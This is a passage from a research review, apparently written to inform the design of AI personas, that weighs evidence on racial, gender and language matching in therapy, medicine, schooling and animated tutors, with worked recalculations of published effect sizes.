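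A study that leaves out clients who quit therapy can miss a benefit of matching. Suppose clients who stay improve by 8 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 10, clients who leave don't improve, and the therapist's race makes no difference to those who stay. If 30 in every 100 mismatched clients leave but only 20 in every 100 matched ones, comparing only those who stay will show no benefit from matching. But when everyone who started is counted, the matched group improves by 6.4 points on average and the mismatched group by 5.6, a difference of 0.8 points, or *d* = 0.08.

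Dropout could therefore hide a benefit about as large as the one researchers have found, but it is very unlikely to hide a large one. On the same assumptions, dropout would have to differ by nearly 80 percentage points to conceal an outcome effect of 0.63, and the early meta-analyses found almost no difference. Ibaraki and Hall read those meta-analyses as evidence that a match has some positive effect on dropout and use of services, but even on their reading the difference in dropout is far smaller than 80 points.

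Dropout could hide more of the difference in outcome if the mismatched clients who stayed were unusually easy to help. But Flückiger and colleagues found that alliance correlated less strongly with dropout (0.18) than with most measures of symptoms. People leave therapy for many reasons, including moving house and feeling better.

People who never book an appointment are a bigger unknown. Someone who closes a clinic's staff page after seeing nobody like themselves will not appear in any of these studies. Meyer and colleagues cite research in which fewer than a third of Asian Americans with a mental disorder sought help, compared with more than half of the general population. Cost, stigma and language also keep people away, so this gap doesn't show how many would have come for an Asian American therapist. If a match did bring them in, the benefit would be real, but it would not show up in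 a comparison of clients already in treatment.

### Giving clients what they ask for

Preference accommodation, or giving clients the therapist, treatment or activity they asked for, has a larger measured effect than racial matching (*d* = 0.28 in the 2018 meta-analysis described earlier). Clients who got what they wanted also dropped out less often. If 20 in every 100 of them dropped out, about 31 in every 100 of the others would.

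A racial match can go against a client's wishes. For example, a client from a small community where everyone knows each other may prefer to see someone from outside it. Similarly, a company that infers a user's race and assigns a matching persona may be doing the opposite of what the user would have chosen.

The mix of clients who do and don't want a match could explain the small average gain from matching without involving the alliance. If a third of clients want a match and gain 0.28 from getting it, while the rest gain nothing, the average gain is about 0.09. A completely different calculation gives the same number, which is a good reason not to put too much weight on either calculation.

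If matching works by giving clients what they asked for, the benefit should be concentrated among those who asked for a match, but if it works through the client's impression of the therapist, clients who never asked could benefit too.

Preference accommodation probably does more than improve first impressions. By the earlier calculation, it would have to raise first impressions by more than one standard deviation to produce an outcome effect of 0.28 through them alone. Clients who choose a treatment may be more willing to carry it out and are more likely to complete it. Some of the difference in outcomes may also arise because clients who were refused what they asked for did worse than they would have if nobody had asked their preference.

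### Cultural skill, and who rates it

If race is only a stand-in, a clinic could instead look for therapists who work well with clients from other cultures, a skill psychologists call multicultural competence. In *A meta-analysis of multicultural competencies and psychotherapy process and outcome*, clients' ratings of this skill correlated with outcome at 0.29, about as strongly as the alliance does.

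The ratings correlated far more strongly, at 0.75, with measures of how therapy was going, such as satisfaction and the alliance with the therapist. A correlation that high adds to the suspicion that clients who are pleased with therapy rate everything highly. Publication bias may also have inflated the average correlation, which was 0.67 in published studies but 0.28 in unpublished dissertations.

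*Psychotherapists' outcomes with White and racial/ethnic minority clients* reviews research that gives another reason for doubt. If cultural competence is a skill that some therapists have and others lack, therapists with higher average ratings should have clients who benefit more. A 2011 study of 31 therapists at a university counselling centre did not find this. Among clients of the same therapist, however, those who gave higher ratings for cultural competence also felt they had gained more. General satisfaction would produce that pattern, although a therapist may also be better attuned to some clients than to others. Therapists' opinions of their own cultural competence were unrelated both to other people's ratings and to clients' improvement.

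The alternative is to judge therapists by their results with different groups of clients. An earlier study compared outcomes for the Black and White clients of 62 community therapists. Twenty-four therapists had better results with Black clients, 12 had better results with White clients, and 26 did about equally well with both. But half the therapists had seen no more than two Black clients, so one unusually good or bad result could determine which of the three categories a therapist fell into.

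The study of college counsellors also found differences of this kind. It was much larger and included only therapists with at least three White and three minority clients. It did not link the differences to therapists' race, age, training or experience, but only 103 of the 251 therapists had supplied information about themselves, which weakens the evidence that these factors don't matter.

### Assigning clients by therapists' records

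A therapist may be very good with depression but poor with substance misuse. In *People of color's relative valuing of having therapist performance data*, Constantino, Gaines and colleagues (2024) describe a randomised trial in which they assigned clients using therapists' past results with different problems. One group saw therapists with a record of success in treating their particular problems. The other group was assigned therapists in the usual way, based mostly on waiting times and office locations. Over up to 16 weeks, the first group improved considerably more (*d* = 0.75), and the benefit was twice as strong for people of colour.

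Neither clients nor therapists knew who was in which group, so clients can't have done better because they were pleased to get a well-chosen therapist or felt the therapist resembled them. The trial shows that how clients are assigned to therapists can change outcomes a great deal without appealing to clients' preferences. It is therefore hard to explain the tiny effect of racial matching by saying that outcomes are difficult to change.

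The effect is surprisingly large, though, at several times what one would expect from the small differences between therapists in the college data. Part of the reason may be that the trial used each therapist's record with specific problems and steered clients away from the therapist's weaknesses, whereas the college study looked at general distress. Still, this is one trial, run by the team that developed the method, and a repeat by another team might well find a smaller benefit.

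Evidence for assigning clients by a therapist's record with their racial group is less advanced. Constantino and colleagues cite an analysis of past cases in which clients who saw a therapist with a good record for their group did better than those who didn't. The clients weren't randomly assigned to therapists, and the analysis used only two racial groups, White clients and everyone else.

Constantino and colleagues also asked 162 people of colour what they would give up for a therapist with a good record. All had been in therapy, were in it or were looking for it. In each question, one therapist had something the respondent might want, such as a shared racial identity, but an unknown record. The other lacked it but had a known success rate with problems like the respondent's. The researchers raised that rate in steps from 10% to 100% and recorded where each person switched to the second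 therapist.

On average, people gave up a racial match once the other therapist's success rate reached about 71%. The threshold was 70% for a shared gender, about the same for a friend's recommendation, and 73% for a convenient location. It was higher for their preferred type of treatment (82%) and a low fee (83%). When the success rate referred to clients of the respondent's own race or ethnicity, the threshold for giving up a racial match was almost unchanged, at 70%.

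So these respondents valued a racial match about as much as a convenient office, and less than a low fee. Once they had to give something up for the match, their preference was much weaker than one might infer from the 0.63. This is an average, and respondents varied widely. The standard deviation was 19 percentage points, so some would have switched to a therapist who helped half of their clients, and others only to one who helped nearly all of them.

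The thresholds are rough. The choices were hypothetical, and the researchers discarded the answers of 91 of the original 253 participants, mostly because of careless responding. Respondents also weren't told how often an average therapist succeeds, so some may have considered a 70% success rate ordinary and others outstanding.

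## Where has a shared identity between people changed real outcomes?

Matching has a tiny average effect in therapy, but in a few other settings a shared identity has changed what people did. Black men in Oakland, California, were much more likely to agree to a blood test after talking to a Black doctor. Black children in Tennessee who had a Black teacher were more likely to finish high school. The equally well-known finding that Black newborns survive more often under Black doctors largely disappears once researchers account for birth weight.

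A shared identity may help for different reasons in each case, and an AI can imitate only some of them.

### The Oakland experiment

Alsan, Garrick and Graziani (2019), in *Does Diversity Matter for Health?*, recruited 1,374 people, mostly at Black barbershops, and offered them a free health check and $50 for attending. About half came. They were less healthy and more often unemployed than those who didn't come, the kind of patients preventive medicine tends to miss. A computer randomly assigned each man to one of 14 male doctors, six Black and eight White or Asian American, and 637 Black men completed the visit.

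Alone in a room, each man first saw his doctor's photograph and a standard text on a tablet, and ticked the services he wanted. He could then change his choices when he met the doctor, who was instructed to encourage every patient to have every service.

| Service | Chose it before meeting a non-Black doctor | Difference with a Black doctor | Chose it after meeting a non-Black doctor | Difference with a Black doctor |
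|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | 56% | +3 points | 72% | +11 points |
| Body mass index | 50% | +2 | 60% | +16 |
| Diabetes test | 37% | +5 | 42% | +20 |
| Cholesterol test | 35% | +1 | 36% | +26 |
| Flu vaccine (without payment) | 20% | −1 | 18% | +10 |

Before patients met the doctor, the doctor's race made no significant difference to any of their choices. After the meeting, it made a significant difference for the three services that involve a needle. The gaps for blood pressure and body mass index were in the same direction but could be due to chance. Black doctors raised the share of patients choosing a cholesterol test from about 36% to 62%, while non-Black doctors persuaded almost nobody to have one.

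Converted to Cohen's *d*, the gaps after the meeting range from about 0.3 to 0.6, at least three times the 0.09 for therapy. This may be partly because agreeing to a test takes a single decision, whereas recovering from depression depends on a great deal besides the helper. Money can also sway a single decision. The researchers offered some men $5 or $10 to choose the flu vaccine, and either amount raised the share who got it by about 22 points, roughly twice the effect of a Black doctor.

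The men rated their visit at about 4.8 out of 5 whichever doctor they saw, and 99% said they would recommend their doctor to a friend. Scores this close to the maximum left little room for a difference, but a clinic that monitored only satisfaction would still have missed the large effect of matching on which tests its patients had. This is the reverse of the pattern in therapy, where matching raises ratings more than outcomes.

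The study had only six Black doctors, and they may simply have happened to be more persuasive. Alsan and colleagues recalculated the results for all 3,003 ways of picking six doctors out of the 14, and only about 2% of these gave a gap in cholesterol testing as large as the real one. Leaving out the most successful Black doctor and the least successful non-Black one also made little difference. The non-Black doctors were, if anything, more confident that they could persuade reluctant patients. The clinic also saw 12 people who did not identify as Black, and they were less likely to choose the needle-based services if they had a Black doctor. Twelve people can't prove much, but they would be expected to choose these services more often with a Black doctor if the Black doctors were more persuasive with everyone.

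The doctors knew that the study aimed to improve preventive care for Black men, and some may have guessed that their own race was being studied. A Black doctor who guessed this might have tried harder. Black doctors spent about four minutes longer with each man, although the extra tests account for most of the difference.

The experiment measured uptake of care, not changes in health. Alsan and colleagues estimate that Black doctors could reduce the gap in cardiovascular deaths between Black and White men by 19%, but this assumes that men whose tests reveal a problem get treatment and stick to it.

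### Why the men changed their minds

The men did not choose fewer services when they saw a photograph of a non-Black doctor, so the result came from something in the conversation, not from a simple dislike of doctors of another race.

Alsan and colleagues think better communication explains the effect. Men with a Black doctor were 10 percentage points more likely to raise health issues unrelated to the tests, and their doctors wrote more notes about them. Both estimates are imprecise, though. The first has a standard error of 15 points, so it is compatible with no difference.

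The researchers also surveyed 1,490 Black and White men about which of several doctors they would choose. Only about half picked a doctor of their own race as the most qualified, but nearly 65% of Black men and 70% of White men thought a doctor of their own race would best understand their concerns. Black men are therefore not alone in expecting a doctor of their own race to understand them better.

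Research on ordinary appointments gives the communication theory little support. Most analyses in the 2024 review by Miller, Duvuuri and colleagues mentioned earlier (*The Relationship of Race/Ethnicity Concordance to Physician-Patient Communication*) found no link between a racial match and communication. *The Relationship of Patient Ethnicity/Race to Physician-Patient Communication* (2025) reviewed 79 studies, and about three quarters of the analyses found no difference in how doctors communicated with patients of different ethnicities. If most doctors already talk to all patients in much the same way, a match would do little to improve communication.

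Trust seems a better explanation, because a patient may believe one doctor but not another who says the same thing. The effect of a Black doctor was largest for the tests that draw blood, which require more trust from the patient. Fifty men had said beforehand that they did not trust doctors at all to make decisions for them. After meeting a Black doctor, they were 14 percentage points more likely to take up the needle-based services than men who trusted doctors completely. One patient refused the flu vaccine for fear of "being experimented on", possibly a reference to the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades.

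Trust and communication are hard to separate because people tell more to those they trust. However, sharing an age group or level of education with the doctor did not predict uptake. This suggests that general similarity was not enough, but the evidence is weaker than the result for race because the researchers did not randomise age or education.

Reviews differ in how they summarise the wider medical literature. *Ending Unequal Treatment* concludes that minority patients generally have better health outcomes with a provider of their own race or ethnicity. *Overcoming the Impact of Students for Fair Admission v Harvard* cites that report in arguing for a more diverse workforce. Washington, Maitre and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Exploring the role of racial/ethnic patient–physician concordance in optimizing health*. In the 31 publications they reviewed, the evidence was strongest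 for patients' experience and more mixed for clinical outcomes, which is similar to the pattern in therapy research.

The review *Impact of workforce racial and ethnic diversity on patient health* also found mixed or neutral results for most outcomes, but matched patients were more likely to seek preventive care. *Racial Disparities in Medication Adherence and the Patient-Provider Relationship* found that matched patients in a large American survey were also more likely to take their medicines as prescribed. Both findings, like the one from Oakland, concern whether people accept care they are offered. But most patients in such studies choose their own doctors, so those with a match may differ in other ways.

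### Teachers and pupils

The evidence from schools covers a much longer period. In the 1980s, Project STAR, a Tennessee experiment on class size, randomly assigned pupils and teachers to classes within each school from kindergarten to third grade. Some children therefore had a teacher of their own race by chance.

In a 2004 study, the economist Thomas Dee found that a year with a teacher of the same race raised maths and reading scores by about three to four percentile points for both Black and White pupils. Seth Gershenson and colleagues later followed up on these pupils. They found that Black pupils who had at least one Black teacher in the early years of school were 9 percentage points more likely to graduate from high school than Black schoolmates who had none, and 6 points more likely to enrol in college. Records from North Carolina showed similar results.

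This is the best evidence that a match can change the course of someone's life. Gershenson and colleagues found that having a Black teacher had no significant long-term effect on White pupils, who should also have benefited if the Black teachers in these schools were simply better. That explanation was possible because the experiment randomised which teacher a child got but not which teachers were Black. The gain in college entry came mainly from two-year colleges, and pupils who enrol don't always get a degree.

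One explanation is that the teacher is a role model. A six-year-old who spends a year with a Black teacher sees that someone like them can do well at school and have a profession. Teachers may also expect more of pupils of their own race, or treat them more fairly. We can't distinguish between these explanations from the graduation figures, and they have different implications for software.

### The dispute over newborn deaths

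In 2020 Brad Greenwood and colleagues published an analysis of about 1.8 million births in Florida between 1992 and 2015. About 0.3% of White babies died in hospital, whatever the race of their doctor. Among Black babies, 0.9% died under White doctors and 0.4% under Black doctors. After the researchers adjusted for insurance, common diagnoses, the hospital and the individual doctor, a benefit of 0.13 percentage points remained, equal to about one in six deaths among Black newborns. The finding was widely reported, and a US Supreme Court justice mentioned it in a 2023 dissent on university admissions.

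The adjustment covered the 65 most common diagnoses. Borjas and VerBruggen (2024), in *Physician–patient racial concordance and newborn mortality*, noticed that none of them was a birth weight below 1,500 grams. Hospital records split that condition across 30 codes, each too rare to make the list. Yet nationally, in 2007, the 3.3% of Black newborns who weighed this little accounted for 81% of Black newborn deaths.

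In Florida, very small Black babies were also much more likely to be under the care of White doctors. Among Black newborns, 3.4% of those with a White doctor weighed less than 1,500 grams, compared with 1.4% of those with a Black doctor. White newborns showed hardly any such difference. One can work out roughly how much of the original gap this explains:

excess of very small babies among Black newborns, compared with White newborns: 2.25 points under White doctors, 0.16 points under Black doctors

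difference between the two: about 2.1 points

extra risk of death for a very small baby: about 18 percentage points

2.1% × 18 ≈ 0.38 points

So birth weight alone accounts for more than three quarters of the unadjusted benefit of 0.49 points.

When Borjas and VerBruggen added very low birth weight to models that compared babies within the same hospital, the remaining benefit of a Black doctor for Black newborns was no longer statistically significant. In the most complete model, it was 0.03 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a benefit of 0.11 to a harm of 0.04. Since about 0.8% of Black newborns died, the data are still compatible with a Black doctor preventing up to one death in seven, but they don't provide good evidence that this happens.

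Hospitals record weight at birth, so controlling for it doesn't hide harm from poor care after birth. Controlling for an illness caused by that care would hide part of the harm.

Newborns have no opinion of their doctors, so a real effect would probably have come from what the doctors did. They might have known more about complications common among Black babies, or taken more care with babies of their own race. Parents' trust could also have played a part. Before the reanalysis, this was some of the most striking evidence that matching protects patients from biased treatment, but it is now weak.

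### Changing the treatment as well as the therapist

Culturally adapted therapy changes the language or content of treatment as well as who delivers it. One programme for children used stories about folk heroes.

Griner and Smith's *Culturally Adapted Mental Health Interventions* found an average effect of *d* = 0.45 across 76 studies (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.53), five times the effect of matching alone. The average was still 0.40 without the 14 studies that had no comparison group.

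Comparing different kinds of programme suggests what might be responsible:

| Feature of the programme | Average *d* |
|---|---|
| All participants of the same race | 0.49 |
| Participants of mixed race | 0.12 |
| Therapist spoke the client's own language, other than English | 0.49 |
| No mention of matching by language | 0.21 |
| Therapist and client of the same ethnicity | 0.44 |
| Clinic tried to match by ethnicity but did not always manage it | 0.31 |
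| No mention of matching by ethnicity | 0.58 |

Programmes in the client's own language had an advantage, and programmes for a single group did much better than mixed ones. Ethnic matching brought no visible extra benefit, but a study that doesn't mention matching may still have had it. For example, a Spanish-language programme for Latino clients probably employed mostly Latino therapists, even if the researchers didn't say so. Most programmes also made several changes at once, so it is difficult to credit the results to any one of them.

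Among Latino participants, the average effect was 0.81 in studies of people who had adapted little to American culture and 0.41 in studies of those who had adapted more. Many of the less adapted participants would have spoken limited English, so this result fits with the importance of language. But each average comes from only seven studies, and the difference just misses statistical significance.

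There are reasons to think 0.45 is too high. Small studies with negative results were scarcer than expected, and the average fell to 0.26 when Griner and Smith corrected for this. The average was 0.93 in studies that measured only satisfaction, compared with 0.39 in those that measured only symptoms. Adapted therapy also had about the same advantage over a waiting list (0.41) as over another treatment (0.40). Any reasonable therapy should have a larger advantage over a waiting list, so the two sets of studies probably differ in other ways.

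A 2016 meta-analysis by Gordon Hall and colleagues included a more direct comparison of adapted treatments with unadapted versions of the same treatment. The adapted versions did better by about 0.5 standard deviations. The evidence for adapting therapy is therefore better than the evidence for matching therapists, though the exact size of the benefit is uncertain.

### Which of these benefits could a machine provide?

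These studies suggest four ways in which a shared identity, or something that often comes with it, could improve outcomes.

| How it could help | Clearest example | Could a matched persona do the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Trust: people accept an offer they would otherwise refuse | Blood tests in Oakland | Perhaps, but probably not with a picture alone |
| Role models: people see what someone like them can achieve | Graduation in Tennessee | Probably not |
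| Knowledge and skill: the helper understands the person's language and culture | Culturally adapted therapy | Yes, but it doesn't need the persona |
| Fairer treatment: the helper is less biased against the person | Newborn deaths, now doubtful | Not by changing the persona's appearance |

The tablet stage in Oakland was much like adding a new face to an app. Each man saw his doctor's photograph three times, and it had no measurable effect on what he chose. Only the doctors argued with the men. A chatbot can also answer a man who believes that flu vaccines cause flu, so it at least has the opportunity to persuade him.

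Whether a chatbot could have the same effect depends on why the men trusted the Black doctors. They may have responded to a manner of speaking, which a persona can imitate, or to a shared history of being treated badly, which a chatbot, like ALEX, doesn't have. Users might trust a chatbot less if they realised that a company had given it a Black face to make them more compliant.

Even a modest effect on trust would still be valuable because Black doctors are scarce. In the national survey data that Alsan and colleagues used, 85% of White respondents said their usual doctor was of their own race, compared with 26% of Black respondents. American medical schools enrolled slightly fewer Black men in 2014 than in 1978. No health service could soon offer a Black doctor to every Black patient who wanted one, but software could quickly give all of those patients a Black persona.

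A role model is harder for an AI persona to replace. A Black teacher went to school and got the job, which is evidence that a Black child can do the same. An animated tutor can't provide that evidence because it has no such history. It might still inspire some children, since children do admire fictional characters.

Knowledge is the easiest benefit of a shared identity for software to provide, and matching the persona to the user adds little to it. A chatbot can reply in Spanish, or suggest a diet that fits Ramadan, without having a Mexican name or a headscarf. Developers can offer these features to everyone who wants them instead of guessing from a user's race. Any trial of a matched persona should therefore give the comparison group the same language and content, so that a benefit of speaking Spanish isn't mistaken for an effect of the persona looking Latino.

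A patient who leaves a prejudiced doctor for a fair one escapes the bias because someone else now makes the decisions, but a user who switches personas still gets the same model. If that model underestimates Black patients' pain, giving it a Black persona will only hide the problem, and the developer needs to correct the model itself.

### Why Black clients may be an exception in therapy

The same distinctions help explain why Cabral and Smith found the largest effects of matching in studies of Black clients. Cultural knowledge is unlikely to be the main reason, because adapted therapy helped all-Black groups about as much as others in Griner and Smith's data (0.45, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for Latino, Asian and Native American groups). Most Black Americans also speak English as their first language, so a shared language can't inflate their results as it might for Latino or Asian clients.

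Trust is a more likely reason. Psychologists use the term "cultural mistrust" for Black Americans' wariness of White people and the institutions they run. In 2001 Arthur Whaley combined 22 studies of it and found a medium-sized association with attitudes and behaviour. The association was no stronger in studies of counselling than in other studies, so the mistrust is not specific to therapy. Younger people were more mistrustful than older ones, which may be one reason adolescents also appear to benefit more from a match, as Jackson and colleagues suggest.

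If a match helps because of trust, it should matter most when a client has to decide whether to accept something, such as a first appointment or a prescription. It should matter less for how quickly committed clients recover. The therapy research supports this only in part. The review by Anna de Haan and colleagues linked a match to less dropout among young people, and the only consistent ethnic difference in it was that Black patients dropped out more often than others. But Shin and colleagues found no reduction in dropout from a match among Black adults.

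How researchers recruit people may explain some of the inconsistency. Therapy studies miss people who never approach a clinic, and the most mistrustful may be among them. The Oakland researchers recruited men at barbershops and paid them to come. Having a Black doctor had a larger effect on the uptake of needle-based services among men without a recent screening than among the rest.

Biased treatment by therapists could also contribute, and the available studies can't rule it out. They would need to compare how the same therapist treats Black and White clients, as well as how each client reacts.

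Even if trust is the right explanation, some Black clients may not want a match. Olaniyan and Hayes (2022), in *Just ethnic matching?*, interviewed 48 ethnic minority students at two British universities about what would make counselling culturally appropriate. Some wanted a counsellor of their own ethnicity, but others wanted broader cultural awareness or a service that treated them as individuals. Olaniyan and Hayes warn that a service focused narrowly on race could make students less willing to seek help. They also cite research in which young British South Asian women worried that White counsellors would be ignorant and South Asian ones would gossip. A chatbot has no social ties to a user's community, but users may have other worries about who reads what they type.

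Race is also a crude guide to shared history. Washington and colleagues point out that most studies of matching group the descendants of people enslaved in the United States with recent immigrants from Africa and the Caribbean. If mistrust comes from what American institutions did to Black Americans, a doctor who grew up in Lagos may not share the experience that makes a match reassuring. A developer designing one persona for "Black users" would have to choose a single accent and manner for people whose families come from Georgia, Jamaica and Nigeria.

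## What happened when software agents were matched to users by race, ethnicity, gender or language?

Matching is easier to test with software than in a clinic. Researchers can give two animated tutors the same script, change only the face, and randomly assign pupils to them, so the tutors are equally skilled and pupils can't choose the one they like. A test at the end of the lesson measures what they learned. Researchers have run experiments like this since the early 2000s. Users often pick a tutor that resembles them and sometimes rate it more highly, but they seldom learn more from it.

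### Which tutor do people pick?

Before their main experiments, Ozogul and colleagues showed 77 middle-school pupils pictures of possible tutors and asked which kind they would like for a lesson on electric circuits. About three quarters of the girls and three quarters of the boys wanted a tutor of their own gender. When another 170 pupils chose a tutor for an actual lesson, 89% picked one of their own gender and 85% picked one of about their own age over an older one. Some of their reasons had little to do with teaching, such as liking a tutor's shoes or believing that "boys are better than girls".

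The preference for one's own race or ethnicity is less uniform. Kim and Wei (2011), in *The impact of learner attributes and learner choice in an agent-based environment*, studied 210 White and Hispanic high-school students learning algebra. Those who could choose a tutor tended to pick one of their own gender and ethnicity. Baylor, Shen and Huang (2003), in *Which Pedagogical Agent do Learners Choose?*, offered 183 undergraduates eight characters, four Black and four White. Black students were more likely than White students to choose a character of their own ethnicity, and felt more positive about their tutor after the lesson. But students most often gave the character's demeanour as the reason for their choice.

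In Cheney (2014), *Users' preference for and perception of animated pedagogical agents*, 120 online workers rated four characters: a Black man, a Black woman, a White man and a White woman. They did not favour the character who shared both their race and their gender. Their ratings followed patterns found in research on how students evaluate teachers, so beliefs about each group may have mattered more than similarity.

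As in therapy, Black people seem to prefer a racial match more strongly than White people do. These studies measured preferences between pictures, and participants did not have to give anything up for a match.

### Tutors of the same gender

In their first experiment, Ozogul and colleagues randomly assigned 197 pupils a tutor of either the same or the opposite gender. Both tutors looked about 12 years old and taught the same 17-minute program. On a 13-point test, pupils with a tutor of their own gender averaged 10.5 and the others averaged 10.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

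The researchers reported that girls rated the program more highly when the tutor matched them. That is correct, but the ratings look different when sorted by the tutor's gender (the scale runs from 0 to 4):

| | Female tutor | Male tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Girls | 2.68 | 2.34 |
| Boys | 2.95 | 2.66 |

Both girls and boys gave higher ratings with the female tutor, although the difference among boys alone was not statistically significant. Across all pupils, the average rating was 2.67 with a matching tutor and 2.64 without one. So the female character was probably just more appealing, as the Black ALEX may have been.

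The second experiment is the one in which pupils who chose their own tutor reportedly did better at applying what they had learned to unfamiliar problems. The published averages for this far transfer are 1.70 out of 3 for pupils who chose and 1.34 for pupils who got a tutor at random. But the figure of 1.70 gives equal weight to four groups of very different sizes:

| Tutor the pupil chose | Number of pupils | Average far transfer score |
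|---|---|---|
| Young, same gender | 128 | 1.17 |
| Older, same gender | 23 | 1.61 |
| Young, opposite gender | 16 | 1.69 |
| Older, opposite gender | 3 | 2.33 |

Three pupils therefore count for as much as 128. If every pupil counts equally, the average for those who chose is:

(128 × 1.17 + 23 × 1.61 + 16 × 1.69 + 3 × 2.33) / 170 ≈ 1.30

By the same calculation, the other pupils averaged 1.34. So the experiment does not show that choosing a tutor helps people learn, though there may be other good reasons to let users choose a persona.

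Ozogul and colleagues also found higher far transfer scores among pupils whose tutor was of the opposite gender. The difference came mostly from the 19 pupils who had chosen such a tutor, who were about half a year older than the rest. Among pupils who were randomly assigned a tutor, the difference was not significant.

Only the 361 pupils across the two experiments who were randomly assigned tutors provide a fair test of matching. Combining their overall test scores, with more weight for the more precise experiment, gives an advantage for matching of *d* = 0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.17 to 0.24). That rules out a medium-sized benefit from a lesson like this, but not one as small as the 0.09 that Cabral and Smith found for racial matching in therapy.

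A Danish experiment in virtual reality had a very different result. In the experiment, reported in *A gender matching effect in learning with pedagogical agents* (Makransky, Wismer and Mayer, 2019), 66 pupils, half of them girls, learned laboratory safety from either Marie, a young female scientist, or a hovering drone. The researchers had predicted that Marie would be a role model for girls and the drone for boys.

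| Measure | Girls' advantage with Marie (*d*) | Boys' advantage with the drone (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Performance during the lesson | 0.98 | 0.41 |
| Retention | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Transfer | 1.03 | 0.23 |

The effects on learning itself are large for girls, but each combination of pupil and instructor had only about 16 pupils. The interval around the girls' transfer result runs from roughly 0.3 to 1.8, and all three results for boys are compatible with no effect. The pupils were also unusual in that they attended a school for pupils with a talent for science, according to University of Copenhagen's *In VR boys learn best when the teacher is a drone*.

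The experiment had no male scientist, so it can't show that boys learn better from a man, or that girls learn better from a woman than from a man. The girls may simply have done better with a person and the boys with a robot. Makransky suggests that the drone appealed to boys because it had some superhero qualities and resembled characters in computer games. If so, it matched boys' interests more than their identity.

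Still, the result for girls is some evidence that a fictional role model can help. Although Marie has no real career, a 13-year-old girl may find it easier to imagine herself in a laboratory after following a young woman around one. If that is the explanation, the benefit should be greatest for pupils who rarely see people like themselves in the subject. The benefit may also depend on age, since Makransky says researchers have not found that university students learn better from a figure who resembles them.

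Other experiments on gender had conflicting results. In one described by Ozogul and colleagues, female high-school and college students learned more mathematics with a male companion, and the researchers suspected that students found a man more credible on the subject. In another they describe, middle-school pupils scored higher in mathematics with a female companion, and the researchers suspected that pupils were used to learning from women. Stereotypes and habits like these can make a gender match help or hinder learning, depending on the subject and the age of the pupils.

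### Tutors of the same race or ethnicity

The clearest evidence that people like a racially matched tutor comes from Baylor and Kim's *The Role of Gender and Ethnicity in Pedagogical Agent Perception* (2003). They randomly assigned 139 students to a Black or White, male or female character. Students found tutors of their own ethnicity more engaging and affable. According to Ozogul and colleagues, this was true of both Black and White students, so one well-made character can't explain the result, as it might for ALEX. However, matched students did not learn more or report being more satisfied.

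Publicity can make this kind of research sound more favourable to matching than it is. *Just Like Me* (2011), a press release from NC State, announced that online training helpers are more effective when they resemble students. It describes an experiment in which Tara Behrend and Lori Foster Thompson gave 257 trainees a computerised trainer. Their abstract, however, reported that similarity of appearance had few effects. Trainees were most engaged when the trainer shared both their race and gender, but neither kind of match affected learning. Ozogul and colleagues point out that trainees also rated a trainer of their own ethnicity as less useful.

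Matching the trainer's feedback style to the trainee's did raise test scores. Some people compare a learner with other learners ("you are in the top 10 percent"), while others compare the learner's work with their earlier work. Behrend and Thompson asked trainees how they would give feedback in various situations. Those whose trainer used the same approach scored higher on a test of facts and liked the trainer more. This resembles Sue and Zane's argument that a shared approach to the problem matters more in therapy than a shared background. A developer could offer either style of feedback without giving the trainer a face.

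Trainees were also more engaged, and liked the trainer more, if they thought its style was similar to their own, whether or not it was. But liking a trainer may also make people think it is more similar to them.

One experiment suggests that a matched tutor can hinder learning. Moreno and Flowerday (2006), in *Students’ Choice of Animated Pedagogical Agents in Science Learning*, let some college students choose a male or female tutor from five ethnicities and assigned tutors to the rest. Among students who chose, those with a tutor of their own ethnicity remembered less, did worse at applying the material and rated the program lower than those with a tutor of another ethnicity.

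Moreno and Flowerday explain this as interference, meaning that students who pick a character because it looks like them may pay attention to the character instead of the science. This is plausible, but the students chose whether to have a matching character. Students of colour chose characters of their own ethnicity more often than White students did, so the comparison is partly between these two groups, which may have differed in how much science they already knew. The experiment gives developers a reason to check for distraction, but it doesn't establish that matching causes it.

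Kim and Wei found that students improved at algebra by about the same amount whatever their gender or ethnicity and whether or not they chose their tutor. Choice affected only how they felt about the lesson, making boys more positive and girls less positive.

A tutor's race can also affect learning independently of matching. In Baylor and Kim's *Pedagogical Agent Design* (2004), students applied what they had learned more successfully when an expert character was Black than when it was White. In a study with only Black students, this effect would look like a benefit of matching.

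*Role of Race and Gender of Pedagogical Agents in Multimedia Learning* (Zhao, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) is the most recent of these experiments and one of the most carefully controlled. The researchers randomly assigned 229 Californian undergraduates to watch a nine-minute video lecture on chemical bonds, given by either a White woman or one of six animated characters. The characters were Asian, Black or White, and male or female, and they copied the woman's words and movements.

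Average recall scores ranged from 6.8 to 7.8 out of 10 across the seven versions. The groups did not differ significantly on recall or on questions that asked them to apply the material. Students also did no better with a character of their own race or gender.

Zhao and colleagues tested for matching effects on eight measures in three ways: by gender, for Asian students against everyone else, and for White students against everyone else. Three of these 24 tests were significant or borderline, while chance alone would produce about one, and all three concerned ratings. Asian students found Asian characters more credible than Black ones (*d* = 0.89). White students tended to feel most positive with White characters. They also tended to find Black characters most engaging, which doesn't support the idea that people prefer their own race.

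The sample included only five Black students, too few to show how matching affects the group for whom it seems to matter most in therapy. The researchers also chose the sample size to detect medium-sized differences among the seven versions, not small effects of matching.

Students rated the real lecturer as more credible (*d* = 0.53) and more engaging (*d* = 0.60) than the animated characters. Their liking for her was almost as strong as the preference for a matched therapist, but they did not learn noticeably more from her in nine minutes.

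Matching also can't have much effect if users don't notice it. In *Recognizing and Relating to the Race/Ethnicity and Gender of Animated Pedagogical Agents*, participants watched short clips and identified Black and White characters very accurately, but were less accurate with Asian, Indian and Hispanic ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore left out Indian and Hispanic characters, although Hispanic students were the largest group in their sample. If a company gives a Hispanic user a face designed to look Hispanic, the user may not recognize it as a match.

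### Accents and dialects

Unlike a face, an accent can affect learning by changing how well students understand the words. In *The Effects of an Embodied Pedagogical Agent's Synthetic Speech Accent*, Do, Akter and colleagues (2022) showed 60 American students a 140-second lesson on how lightning forms. The same female character spoke with either an American or an Indian synthetic accent. None of the students had experience with an Indian language.

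Women answered 62% of a short multiple-choice quiz correctly after hearing the American accent, compared with 36% after the Indian one. Men answered 59% and 56% correctly, respectively. The accent made no significant difference when students explained lightning in their own words or applied what they had learned. Overall, students did not rate the American-accented tutor more favourably than the Indian-accented one.

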